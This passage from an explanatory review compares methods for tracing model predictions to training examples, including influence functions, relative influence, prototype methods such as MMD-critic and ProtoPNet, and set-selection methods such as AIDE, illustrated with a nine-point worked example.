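The usual methods differ in weight and kernel. Influence functions take the weight from the example's error at the end of training and use a kernel that includes the inverse Hessian. Representer points use the features that enter the last layer. TracIn needs a separate kernel for each checkpoint, so Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension of the form rather than an instance of it.

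None of the axioms involves retraining, so they don't determine which choice best predicts the effect of removing data. Tsai and colleagues tested this separately on small networks with two classes. For each query, they removed up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples a method rated as lowering the query's score the most, and measured how much the score rose after retraining. A larger rise is better.

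| Method | CIFAR-10 images | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Representer points | 1.65 | 0.37 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 2.84 | 1.59 |
| Influence functions | 3.02 | 0.26 |
| Influence kernel, with weights added up over training | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Gradient kernel, with weights added up over training | 3.26 | 2.08 |

The weight made a clear difference. Summing each example's errors over all of training worked better than using only the final errors, probably because the final errors are small once the network fits the data. Influence functions did little better than random removal on the comments, but Tsai and colleagues calculated them only from the last layer for that test.

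*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) treats the search for the most influential example as a search for the training example closest to the query in a space based on gradients. The most influential example, which has the largest dot product with the query, is guaranteed to be the closest only if all the training examples' vectors are equally long. In the nine-point example, D's curvature-adjusted gradient is about five times as long as any other point's.

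### When one outlier leads many rankings

An example with a very long gradient has a large dot product with the gradient of almost any query, unless the two are at right angles. The same few outliers can therefore top many rankings. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) argue that such examples make poor explanations for ordinary users, who may lose confidence in a model when the same strange example seems to be the reason for very different predictions.

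Relative influence finds the training example whose reweighting can change the query's loss the most while changing the model as a whole by no more than a fixed amount. One version limits how far the parameters move. The other limits the average squared change in loss over the data, with possible outcomes weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

A small change in an outlier's weight moves the model a long way, so the limit allows only a small change in that weight. In the linear approximation, applying the limit is equivalent to dividing the absolute influence score by a measure of the example's overall effect. The first version divides by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ, which is how far the example moves the parameters. The second divides by √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ), the square root of the example's influence on its own loss.

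Both versions rank the training examples by the size of a cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Each score is the cosine multiplied by a factor that depends only on the query, so the factor doesn't affect the ranking. Gradient cosine, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, also ignores length but doesn't adjust for curvature.

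| Examples | Absolute influence | Relative influence, limited parameter change | Relative influence, limited loss change | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at (1, 0) | 0.469 | 0.490 | 0.685 | 1 |
| Four at (0, 1) | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.354 | 0.433 | −0.71 |

For D, the second version is 1.5 / √12 = 0.433, and for an example at (1, 0) it is 0.469 / √0.469 = 0.685. The order reverses, so the query's exact matches now come first. This ranking is less useful for finding out why the prediction is wrong, because D is the source of the error.

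Barshan and colleagues measured how often the same training images were selected for different test images. They listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which could have given up to 50,000 different images. Influence functions selected only 4,869, while relative influence selected about 26,430 on average. The network gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.51 on the images that influence functions selected, compared with more than 0.9 on those that relative influence selected.

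For example, one model guesses which language a surname comes from, and it correctly classified Vasyukov as Russian. Influence functions ranked Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, including Nasikan and Jugai, as the most helpful examples. Relative influence instead selected names that all end in "kov", such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

To measure what is lost under the constraint, one experiment removed the top example for each of 100 queries from a digit classifier's training data and retrained the model each time.

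| Method that chose the removed image | Average change in the query's loss | Average size of the change in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence, limited parameter change | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Relative influence, limited loss change | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Influence functions found the images with the largest effect on the query and on everything else. The images chosen by relative influence had about four-fifths as much effect on the query but disturbed the parameters only a tenth as much. The nearest neighbours had less than half the effect of the images from influence functions. But the standard errors are about 0.0025, so the gap between influence functions and relative influence could be due to chance, and even the nearest-neighbour result is only suggestive.

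Relative influence also selects mostly different examples from a nearest-neighbour search. Its top examples overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26–35% on the digits and by less than 6% on CIFAR-10. Barshan and colleagues do not claim that it is better for every purpose. They suggest that a data scientist who suspects faults in the data may want both lists, and they leave user preferences to a future study.

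### Do class tests measure accuracy?

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 ways of choosing a training example to accompany a prediction, using six data sets of images, text and tables. It set three tests as minimum requirements for these methods.

The model randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on the trained model. It ranks the training examples for a query once with the trained model and again with an untrained model with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method does not reflect what the model learned. The test comes from earlier work on saliency maps. Distance between raw inputs always fails the test because it doesn't use the model.

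The identical class test requires the top training example to belong to the class the model predicted for the query. Hanawa and colleagues give the example of a system that calls an image a cat and supports this with a picture of a dog. For the stricter identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained models on those. The top example for a picture of a cat must then also be a cat, not just another member of the same merged class.

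| Method | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

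Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions selected a training example of the predicted class little more than a third of the time. They traced this to the very few training images with long gradients. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected those images almost exclusively, regardless of the query's class. Gradient cosine avoids the problem because it divides out the gradient's length. Based on these results, they recommend gradient cosine for explanations that use similar cases.

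The near-perfect class score is partly due to how gradient cosine is calculated. In a linear classifier, gradient cosine equals the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between their two lists of errors, which have one entry per class. The error is negative or zero for an example's own label and positive or zero for every other class, so the error cosine can be negative only when the two examples have different labels. Since the query's gradient uses the predicted label, the method favours examples of the predicted class by construction. The error cosine alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must also carry useful information.

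A more basic objection is that the class tests measure plausibility rather than causal accuracy. Hanawa and colleagues say that this is the purpose of the two tests. They reason that people who see a mismatched example will think the model has made a mistake, and will then ignore even its correct predictions. A method that chose a random training image with the predicted label would explain nothing, yet it would always pass the identical class test. Its rankings for the trained and untrained models would also hardly correlate, so it would fail only the subclass test.

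The class tests can also penalise a correct answer. Koh and Liang calculated influence for two models that classify photographs as dogs or fish. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by their distance in pixels. The other was Inception v3, a deep network in which they trained only the last layer. They chose a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly.

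The kernel classifier behaved much like a nearest-neighbour search. Training images far from the test photograph in pixel distance had almost no influence, and among the closer ones, fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. In the deep network, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and one of the five most helpful training images was a dog.

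An image of a dog can help the network recognise a fish for the same reason that the examples at (0, 1) affect a query they share no features with. Once the Hessian is included, the similarity between two inputs can be negative, and a negative similarity combined with the opposite label gives a positive score. Training only the last layer on fixed features makes the network a logistic regression, and influence scores for logistic regression closely match the results of retraining. The dog image therefore probably did influence the prediction, but the class test would have counted it as an error if it had ranked first.

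The tests are still useful for detecting one fault, which is returning the same few outliers for every query. The relevant test of whether examples caused a prediction is to remove them and retrain the model.

### Removing neighbours and retraining

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran this test on BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned for two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Rankings by similarity of last-layer features correlated only modestly with rankings by gradients, but including the Hessian hardly changed the order.

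For 50 test cases in each task, they removed the top 50 or 500 training examples, retrained the model and recorded how much the probability of its original prediction fell. The similarity figures here use cosine similarity.

| Method that chose the removed examples | Film reviews, 50 removed | Film reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
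| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Feature similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |

No method was consistently best. On the sentence pairs, removing the 50 most similar examples had about twice the effect of removing the 50 that influence functions chose, which had no more effect than removing 50 at random. With 500 removed, influence functions did better. Their scores were calculated from the last layer alone, so the results are weak evidence about influence calculated over a whole network. Still, two rankings that agree only modestly can both identify examples that matter, particularly when hundreds of training sentences support the same prediction.

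Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for a known flaw in the sentence-pair model. Such models tend to predict that a second sentence follows from the first if it repeats many of the same words. For 1,000 pairs designed to trigger this error, they examined the training examples that each method ranked highest for the mistaken predictions. Word overlap within those examples was 0.56 for feature similarity and 0.55 for the length-corrected gradient methods, compared with 0.43 for influence functions and 0.40 for random examples. Similarity according to a separate sentence model, without fine-tuning, did no better than random, so the nearest neighbours revealed the flaw only when distance was measured with the flawed model's own features.

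Influence also takes far longer to compute than similarity. On the graphics processor used in the experiments, influence over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per query, while similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For all 1,821 film-review test sentences, that works out to about six days for influence and 0.2 seconds for similarity.

A study on images shows that removal tests are hard to interpret. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours of 500 test images and retrained a network from scratch after each removal. On CIFAR-10, the predicted label changed for 21.2% of the test images after one neighbour was removed and for 19.5% after 20 were removed. On handwritten digits, it changed for 1% or fewer. Removing influential examples instead of nearest neighbours gave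 similar figures.

One image out of 50,000 is unlikely to decide the label of a fifth of all queries, and 20 images are unlikely to matter no more than one. The average loss on the CIFAR-10 queries also fell after the neighbours were removed, although removing good supporting examples should raise it. Random variation between training runs is the more likely explanation. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report results for removing random images or for retraining on the full data, which would separate this variation from the effect of the neighbours. They also searched for influential images among only 1,000 sampled training images, which they suggest may be why the two methods looked alike.

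### Models that decide by neighbours

The same study measured how often the label of the nearest training image matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the two agreed for 33% of test images using features from the network's first layer and 88% using features from its last layer. On the digits, they agreed for 99.8% using last-layer features. If the neighbours' labels match the network's predictions this often, one option is to use those labels to make the prediction.

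Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the training examples closest to the query in the representations inside a trained network, and predicts from their labels. Su, Li and Lease extend the idea to other simple models in *Wrapper Boxes*. They train a language model as usual, then pass the features from its second-to-last layer to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree or a clustering method, which makes the final prediction.

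The neighbours in such a system faithfully explain its answer because the system computed the answer from them, but they are faithful only to the new system. Su and colleagues stress that a wrapper box does not try to approximate the original network and may give a different answer. On tests of toxic-speech detection and sentence-pair reasoning, wrapper boxes had largely comparable accuracy to the original models. Between 12% and 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in favour of the wrapper box.

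In the nine-point example, a model that averages the labels of the query's four nearest training examples, all at (1, 0), correctly predicts 0.5. Those four examples fully explain this prediction but not the linear model's prediction of 1, even though they are the query's nearest neighbours in both cases. If the averaging model uses five neighbours instead, D becomes the fifth and raises the prediction to (4 × 0.5 + 4) / 5 = 1.2, so D is both a neighbour and a cause of the error.

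*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes a way to measure this kind of faithfulness without retraining. The measure, called consistency, is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also receive the same prediction. The linear model does poorly on it. The inputs (1, 0) and (1.3, 0.2) have the same four nearest examples, but the model predicts 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. A model that averages the labels of those four examples must predict 0.5 for both.

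An explanation can be consistent even when the reader cannot check that it is. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that someone shown one neighbour cannot confirm that it is the nearest without access to the whole collection. They suggest stating a distance instead, so that the example applies to every input within that distance.

Showing the complete explanation can also be impractical. If a wrapper box uses hundreds of examples for each decision, a reader cannot take them all in. Su and colleagues write that the developer can either show only some of the examples, which makes the explanation less faithful, or build a model that uses fewer examples but may be less accurate.

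Even a complete list of neighbours explains only how the network reached its decision from features it had already learned. It does not identify the training examples that shaped those features. The network learned them from the entire training set, so retraining it without one example could change which cases are close together.

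## How do prototypes differ from influential examples?

Prototype methods choose a set of examples that together represent the data. Influence functions score each training example separately for one query.

In the nine-point example, the four training examples at (1, 0) all have an influence score of +0.469, so the five examples with the largest scores in magnitude are D and four copies of the same point. A prototype method takes one example from (1, 0) and the next from another part of the data, because a second copy would add nothing to the set. The influence scores also change with the query. For a query at (0, 1) with the label 0.5, the examples at (0, 1) are the helpful ones and those at (1, 0) are slightly harmful. The prototypes stay the same because their calculation doesn't involve a query.

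### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes and criticisms

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex data set, and that people also need to see criticisms, the examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and criticisms.

The method measures similarity with a kernel, which here gives 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of points. Its square needs only three averages:

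MMD² = average similarity within the data − 2 × average similarity between data and prototypes + average similarity within the prototypes

The first average is the same whichever prototypes we choose. Making MMD² as small as possible therefore means making this quantity as large as possible:

J = 2 × average similarity between data and prototypes − average similarity within the prototypes

The first part of J is large when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the second part penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so MMD-critic builds the set greedily, starting with no prototypes and repeatedly adding the example that gives the highest J.

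For the nine-point example, we can use exp(−squared distance) as the kernel. The similarity is then 0.135 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.368 between D and any other example.

| Prototypes | J |
|---|---|
| D | −0.124 |
| One at (1, 0) | 0.091 |
| Two at (1, 0) | 0.091 |
| One at (1, 0), and D | 0.300 |
| One at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | 0.523 |
| One at (1, 0) and two at (0, 1) | 0.475 |
| One at (1, 0), one at (0, 1), and D | 0.492 |

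Examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for first prototype, so the first comes from one of these locations and the second from the other. With these two prototypes, MMD² is only 0.010. Adding any third prototype lowers J, so two are enough.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how well the data and the prototypes cover a point x:

f(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

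The value is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the data around x and negative where they overrepresent it. D's value is 0.438 − 0.368 = +0.070, and the value for the other eight examples is 0.545 − 0.568 = −0.022. MMD-critic picks the example with the largest absolute value, so D is the criticism. When it picks several criticisms, it adds a term that rewards variety, so that they don't all show the same oddity.

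Whether an example is a criticism depends on how many prototypes we ask for. If we required three, D would be the third, because adding it gives a higher J than adding another copy of an ordinary example.

If adding an example never lowers J, and each addition helps less as the set grows, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible J. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, gives sufficient conditions on the kernel for this guarantee. One of them limits the similarity between any two different examples to 1/870 for nine examples, and to about one in a billion for 1,000. With a kernel that narrow, every example counts as unlike all the others, so none is typical. The nine-point example breaks the condition, and J falls when we add a third prototype. The greedy pair is still the best pair, as the table shows.

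In a set of photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups. The participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen images. The study had only four participants and their results varied widely, so it is weak evidence that criticisms help.

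### When the criticism and the influential example differ

D is both the criticism and the most influential example. MMD-critic selected it from the inputs alone, without using the labels or the model. D's influence score is large mainly because of the model's error on it, which depends on its label. The two methods agree here because D has both an unusual input and an unusual label.

If D's label were 1 instead of 4, weights of 0.5 would fit all nine examples exactly, so every gradient, and therefore every influence score, would be zero. D would still be the criticism because its input would be the same.

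Suppose we also mistype the label of one example at (1, 0) as 4. The fitted weights become 1.229 and 0.354, and the mistyped example gets an influence score of −3.79, almost four times as large as any other. MMD-critic gives the same result as before. It could choose the mistyped example as a prototype, because that example has the same input as the other three at (1, 0).

A variant of MMD-critic does use labels. It sets the similarity of two examples to zero if their labels differ, which would separate the mistyped example from its neighbours. Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on handwritten digits by giving each test image the label of its nearest prototype. The variant did slightly worse than the version without labels.

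The choice of prototypes can also depend on a model through the features used to compare examples. MMD-critic compared the dog photographs using 2,048 numbers that a neural network had produced for each image, so the network's features determined which dogs counted as typical. As Poché and colleagues describe, developers can select prototypes using the internal representation of the model they want to explain. They can also run the model on prototypes and criticisms to look for weaknesses. M-PEER, a method for regression, chooses prototypes using both the training data and the model's outputs.

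A prototype is a typical example, but not necessarily one that had much effect on the model. A photograph with many near-copies in the training data can be a good prototype even though removing it would hardly affect the model.

### Prototypes that take part in the prediction

Some neural networks use prototypes to make their predictions. The best known is ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photographs of 200 bird species. Its prototypes are small patches of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

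1. Convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers that describes one region of the image.
2. The network compares each prototype, which is a list of the same length, with all 49 cells. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
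3. It keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. This score measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the photograph.
4. For each species, it multiplies the prototypes' scores by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954 and the one for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

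Chen and colleagues give each species ten prototypes, so the network has 2,000. In the first of three training stages, the network learns the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. A prototype's weight is fixed at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls each training image towards at least one prototype of its own species, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other species.

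After this stage, a prototype is just a list of numbers and may not correspond to any real image. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the closest patch from the training images of its species. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

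Projection could change the predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on its effect. If projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it lowers the correct species' total, or raises any other species' total, by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ is between 0 and 1. A correct prediction stays correct if the top two totals are at least twice this amount apart. With ten prototypes per species, the required gap is at least 13.9. This is large compared with the scores in the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, where the head and wing prototypes score 6.5 and 4.4. The theorem therefore covers only very confident predictions, though others may also stay the same after projection.

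Across six base networks, ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, ranging from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher. Adding up the outputs of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs, but a reader would then have three times as many prototypes to consider.

ProtoPNet's explanation is part of its calculation. If a prototype has a score of 6.5 and a weight of 1, it adds 6.5 to the species' total, and we can check this without retraining the network. But the number doesn't measure the effect of the training image that supplied the patch. If we deleted that image and trained again, projection would probably choose a similar patch from another photograph of the same species, and the prediction might not change. Like representer points, the prototype's contribution also leaves out any effect the image had on the earlier layers.

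### Similarity inside the network

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learned.

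In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues objected that two patches can be close together inside a network without looking alike to a person. ProtoPNet's training doesn't rule this out, because every term in its loss concerns the species labels, not whether two patches look alike. Any pattern that separates the species in the training photographs, including one in the background, can reduce the loss.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem is limited. For example, the patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. They write that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same part of the bird and mostly come from the same species. The exceptions were usually background patches, which they could remove automatically. However, the researchers judged for themselves what each patch showed, and their inspection can't determine which property of an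 albatross head the network used.

The picture shown with a prototype can also mislead. To draw it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and puts a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. But deep convolutional layers combine information from wide areas of an image, so the score may also depend on pixels outside the rectangle.

One way to address the objection is to explain the similarity itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for ProtoPNet that changes one property of an image at a time, such as hue or shape, and measures how much the similarity score changes. If changing the hue hardly affects the score but distorting the shape lowers it sharply, a caption can state that the network matched the shape. The method helps only with properties that someone has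 thought to test.

Other researchers changed how the network combines its prototypes. ProtoTree, which Poché and colleagues describe, arranges them in a decision tree. At each branch, the similarity between the image and one prototype determines the route, so a reader can follow a short sequence of comparisons instead of a long sum. Hoffmann and colleagues' objection still applies, because each branch relies on similarity measured inside the network.

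### Choosing a few influential examples as a set

A person can read perhaps five or ten training examples, but the five most influential may be near-copies of each other, or outliers that rank highly for almost every query. Several methods therefore choose examples as a set, as prototype selection does, while still using influence scores.

Umang Bhatt and colleagues proposed DIVINE in 2021. It chooses the set of examples with the largest sum of influence and diversity, where a constant γ sets the weight of diversity. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) reimplemented it in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. They tried 20 values of γ for each query and kept the one that put the selected examples furthest apart on average. Like Bhatt and colleagues, they report that the method can favour outliers, a drawback that arises because outliers are far from everything else and so make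 almost any set more diverse.

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) first separates the examples by role, using the sign of each example's influence score and whether its label matches the prediction.

| | Label matches the prediction | Label differs from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support: similar cases with the same outcome | Support by contrast: cases that show what the other class looks like |
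| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast: cases of the predicted class that the query does not resemble | Oppose: similar cases with the other outcome |

Which groups AIDE shows depends on what the reader wants to know. It shows both kinds of support if the prediction seems correct, and all four groups if the prediction is wrong. If the right answer is unclear, it shows support and opposition so that the reader can weigh one against the other.

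Nematov and colleagues illustrate the last case with a classifier that had a known fault: it had learned to associate snow with wolves. Suppose it labels a husky in snow as a wolf. The supporting examples should be wolves in snow, and the opposing examples huskies in snow. The examples that support by contrast should be huskies without snow, because they strengthen the link between snow and wolves. A reader who compares the groups could notice that snow appears in the first two but not the third. The supporting examples alone would show only wolves in snow, which might look like good evidence.

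There is a mathematical reason to show opposing examples mainly when a prediction is doubtful or wrong. For a two-class classifier with the standard logarithmic loss, Nematov and colleagues prove that an example's influence score on the query, computed with the correct label, equals its score computed with the wrong label, with the sign reversed, multiplied by the odds the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, those odds are 1 to 9, so an example that supports the wrong label opposes the correct one only a ninth as strongly. If that probability is 0.1, the example opposes the correct label nine times as strongly as it supports the wrong one.

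Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples with extreme scores. The cut-offs are three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile and three below the lower quartile, where the interquartile range is the distance between those quartiles. This filter needs a large data set to work. On the nine-point example it would discard everything, including D, whose score of −1.5 is above the lower cut-off of −1.78.

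AIDE then builds a small set from the remaining examples, one at a time, to maximise this total:

0.2 × sum of influence sizes + 0.8 × sum of similarities to the query + 0.5 × diversity of the set

Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the selected examples. Nematov and colleagues chose the weights by trial. The large weight on similarity suppresses outliers unrelated to the query. Relative influence also pushes outliers down the ranking, but AIDE can keep one that is close to the query. Nematov and colleagues argue that the reader may need such an outlier if the query is an outlier too.

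### Coverage instead of diversity

Schoenegger and Roth measure coverage with facility location, a problem named after choosing where to build warehouses so that every customer is near one. The candidate examples are the customers, and the selected examples are the warehouses. The coverage of the selected set is the sum of each candidate's similarity to its nearest selected example. An outlier adds little coverage because few examples are near it, even though it may add a lot of diversity.

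They start from the 100 highest-ranked examples for a query and repeatedly add the one with the largest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

The cost is lower for examples with more influence. At λ = 0 only influence matters, and at λ = 1 only coverage does.

We can apply this rule to the nine-point example with the same kernel as before. We rank the points by the size of their influence scores and assign costs from 1 for the most influential point to 9 for the least.

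| λ | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (influence only) | D | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | D | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 (coverage only) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | The other of these | D |

When examples are selected by influence alone, the third is a copy. Selecting by coverage alone gives the same two points as MMD-critic, followed by D, so an explanation limited to two examples would omit D, the source of the error. The mixed rule selects D first and then one example from each group.

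### Scoring a selection without retraining

Schoenegger and Roth propose the selection relevance score to compare selection methods. It measures how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients can reproduce the query's gradient, where the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is the squared length of the query's gradient divided by the squared error of the reconstruction, with both averaged over many queries. They express this ratio in decibels, so 10 dB means a ratio of 10 and −10 dB means a ratio of one tenth. At 0 dB, the reconstruction is no more accurate than a list of zeros.

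In the nine-point example, the query's gradient is (0.5, 0). If we select a single example, its weight has to be 1.

| Selected example | Its gradient | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | Unlimited |
| One at (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −3.0 dB |
| D | (−2, −2) | 10.25 | −16.1 dB |

D, the most influential example, gets the worst score, and the least influential example scores much better. D's gradient points away from the query's and is far longer, and we can't shrink it because of the fixed weight. Without the fixed weight, we could always set the weights to zero, so the best score would never be below 0 dB.

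Schoenegger and Roth tested the score on three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions. For 1,000 queries, they ranked about 86,600 training examples with three methods: DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. DataInf and LESS use only the small set of parameters that fine-tuning added to the model. The table gives the average scores for selections of ten examples, where "top" means the largest scores regardless of sign.

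| How the ten examples were selected | DataInf and LESS | Word overlap (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | +22.2 dB |
| AIDE, without its use of labels | −20.7 and −20.4 dB | +22.1 dB |
| DIVINE | −17.3 and −19.6 dB | +23.8 dB |
| Facility location, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 and −20.2 dB | +30.0 dB |
| Facility location, λ = 1 | −19.5 and −19.3 dB | +15.5 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
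| Bottom of the ranking | −0.1 and −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

Choosing examples as a set improved the influence-based selections by a few decibels, but they still scored far below random selection. DIVINE, which Schoenegger and Roth criticise for favouring outliers, improved the DataInf selections more than their own method did. For word overlap, combining rank and coverage worked best, and coverage alone did worse than taking the top ten.

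A score of −22 dB means that the squared error was about 160 times the squared length of the query's gradient. Since the weights add up to 1, this can happen only if the weighted average of the selected gradients is more than ten times as long as the query's gradient. The low scores are therefore at least partly due to examples with very long gradients, the same ones that dominate influence rankings. Schoenegger and Roth write that other rules for the weights gave similar rankings in preliminary tests, so the order of the methods may stay the same under other rules even if the size of the gap changes.

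The good result for the least influential examples needs similar caution. Schoenegger and Roth attribute it to the fact that removing these examples is least likely to change the prediction, but examples unrelated to the query would also score close to 0 dB. Ten unrelated gradients of the same length as the query's mostly cancel out when averaged and score about −0.4 dB, and shorter ones score even closer to 0. Only the word-overlap selections scored well above 0 dB.

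### Does the score predict the effect of training?

Schoenegger and Roth checked the score against a separate measure. They trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and recorded how much more this raised the likelihood of its original answer than a step on random examples did. They first confirmed that this measure responds to relevant data. Training on the query itself raised the likelihood more than training on a random example in 98.5% of cases.

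The correlation between the relevance score and this effect was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those scoring above 0 dB. Schoenegger and Roth expected this pattern because training on unrelated examples should have no consistent effect on the answer, however unrelated they are. They conclude that a score above 0 dB is a useful sign that the examples support the model's output.

Above 0 dB, a higher score predicted more support for the original answer only when word overlap had produced the ranking. The correlation for word overlap was between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the model. For DataInf and LESS, it was negative in all three models, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42.

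The experiment also doesn't show that word overlap is better at finding the examples that caused an output. It used one extra training step to measure how the examples would change the finished model, rather than how they affected the original training, which a leave-one-out effect measures. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the word-overlap examples may have had little or no influence during training, for instance because the model had already learned the same thing from other data. They also can't tell whether the influence-based selections scored badly because the estimates were wrong.

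The score is designed for explanations that show support for a prediction. It is less suited to investigating an error, as in the nine-point example, where it ranks D last.

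## How does tracing a prediction to training data differ from highlighting or changing its input?

Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs explain a prediction using only the query and the trained model. They show how the output would change if the query were different and the model stayed the same. An influence score keeps the query fixed and estimates how the model's loss on it would change if the training data had been different.

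In the nine-point example, the model predicts 1 for the query at (1, 0), whose label is 0.5. We can change that prediction by changing either the query's input or the training data.

| What we change | What stays fixed | Query's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model and the query | 1 |
| Set the query's first feature to 0 | The model | 0 |
| Move the query to (0.5, 0) | The model | 0.5 |
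| Remove D and retrain | The query | 0.5 |
| Remove one example at (1, 0) and retrain | The query | 1.132 |

Moving the query and removing D both lower the prediction to 0.5, but these changes are useful to different people. A loan applicant can sometimes change their own details, while only the developer can change the training data.

### Scoring the parts of the input

The gradients in an influence score measure how a loss changes with the model's parameters. An input gradient instead measures how the output changes with each feature of the input while the parameters stay fixed. For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights, which is (1, 1) in the nine-point example.

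The input gradient is (1, 1) for every input, even though the model predicts 1 for the query and 2 for D. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, so a reader cannot recover the prediction from it. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that a classifier's input gradients can also be too small to be informative when the query is far from the decision boundary between predicted classes. A small change to any one feature then hardly affects the output, even if the features together decide it.

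Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. For the query, this gives (1 × 1, 1 × 0) = (1, 0), which attributes the whole prediction to the first feature.

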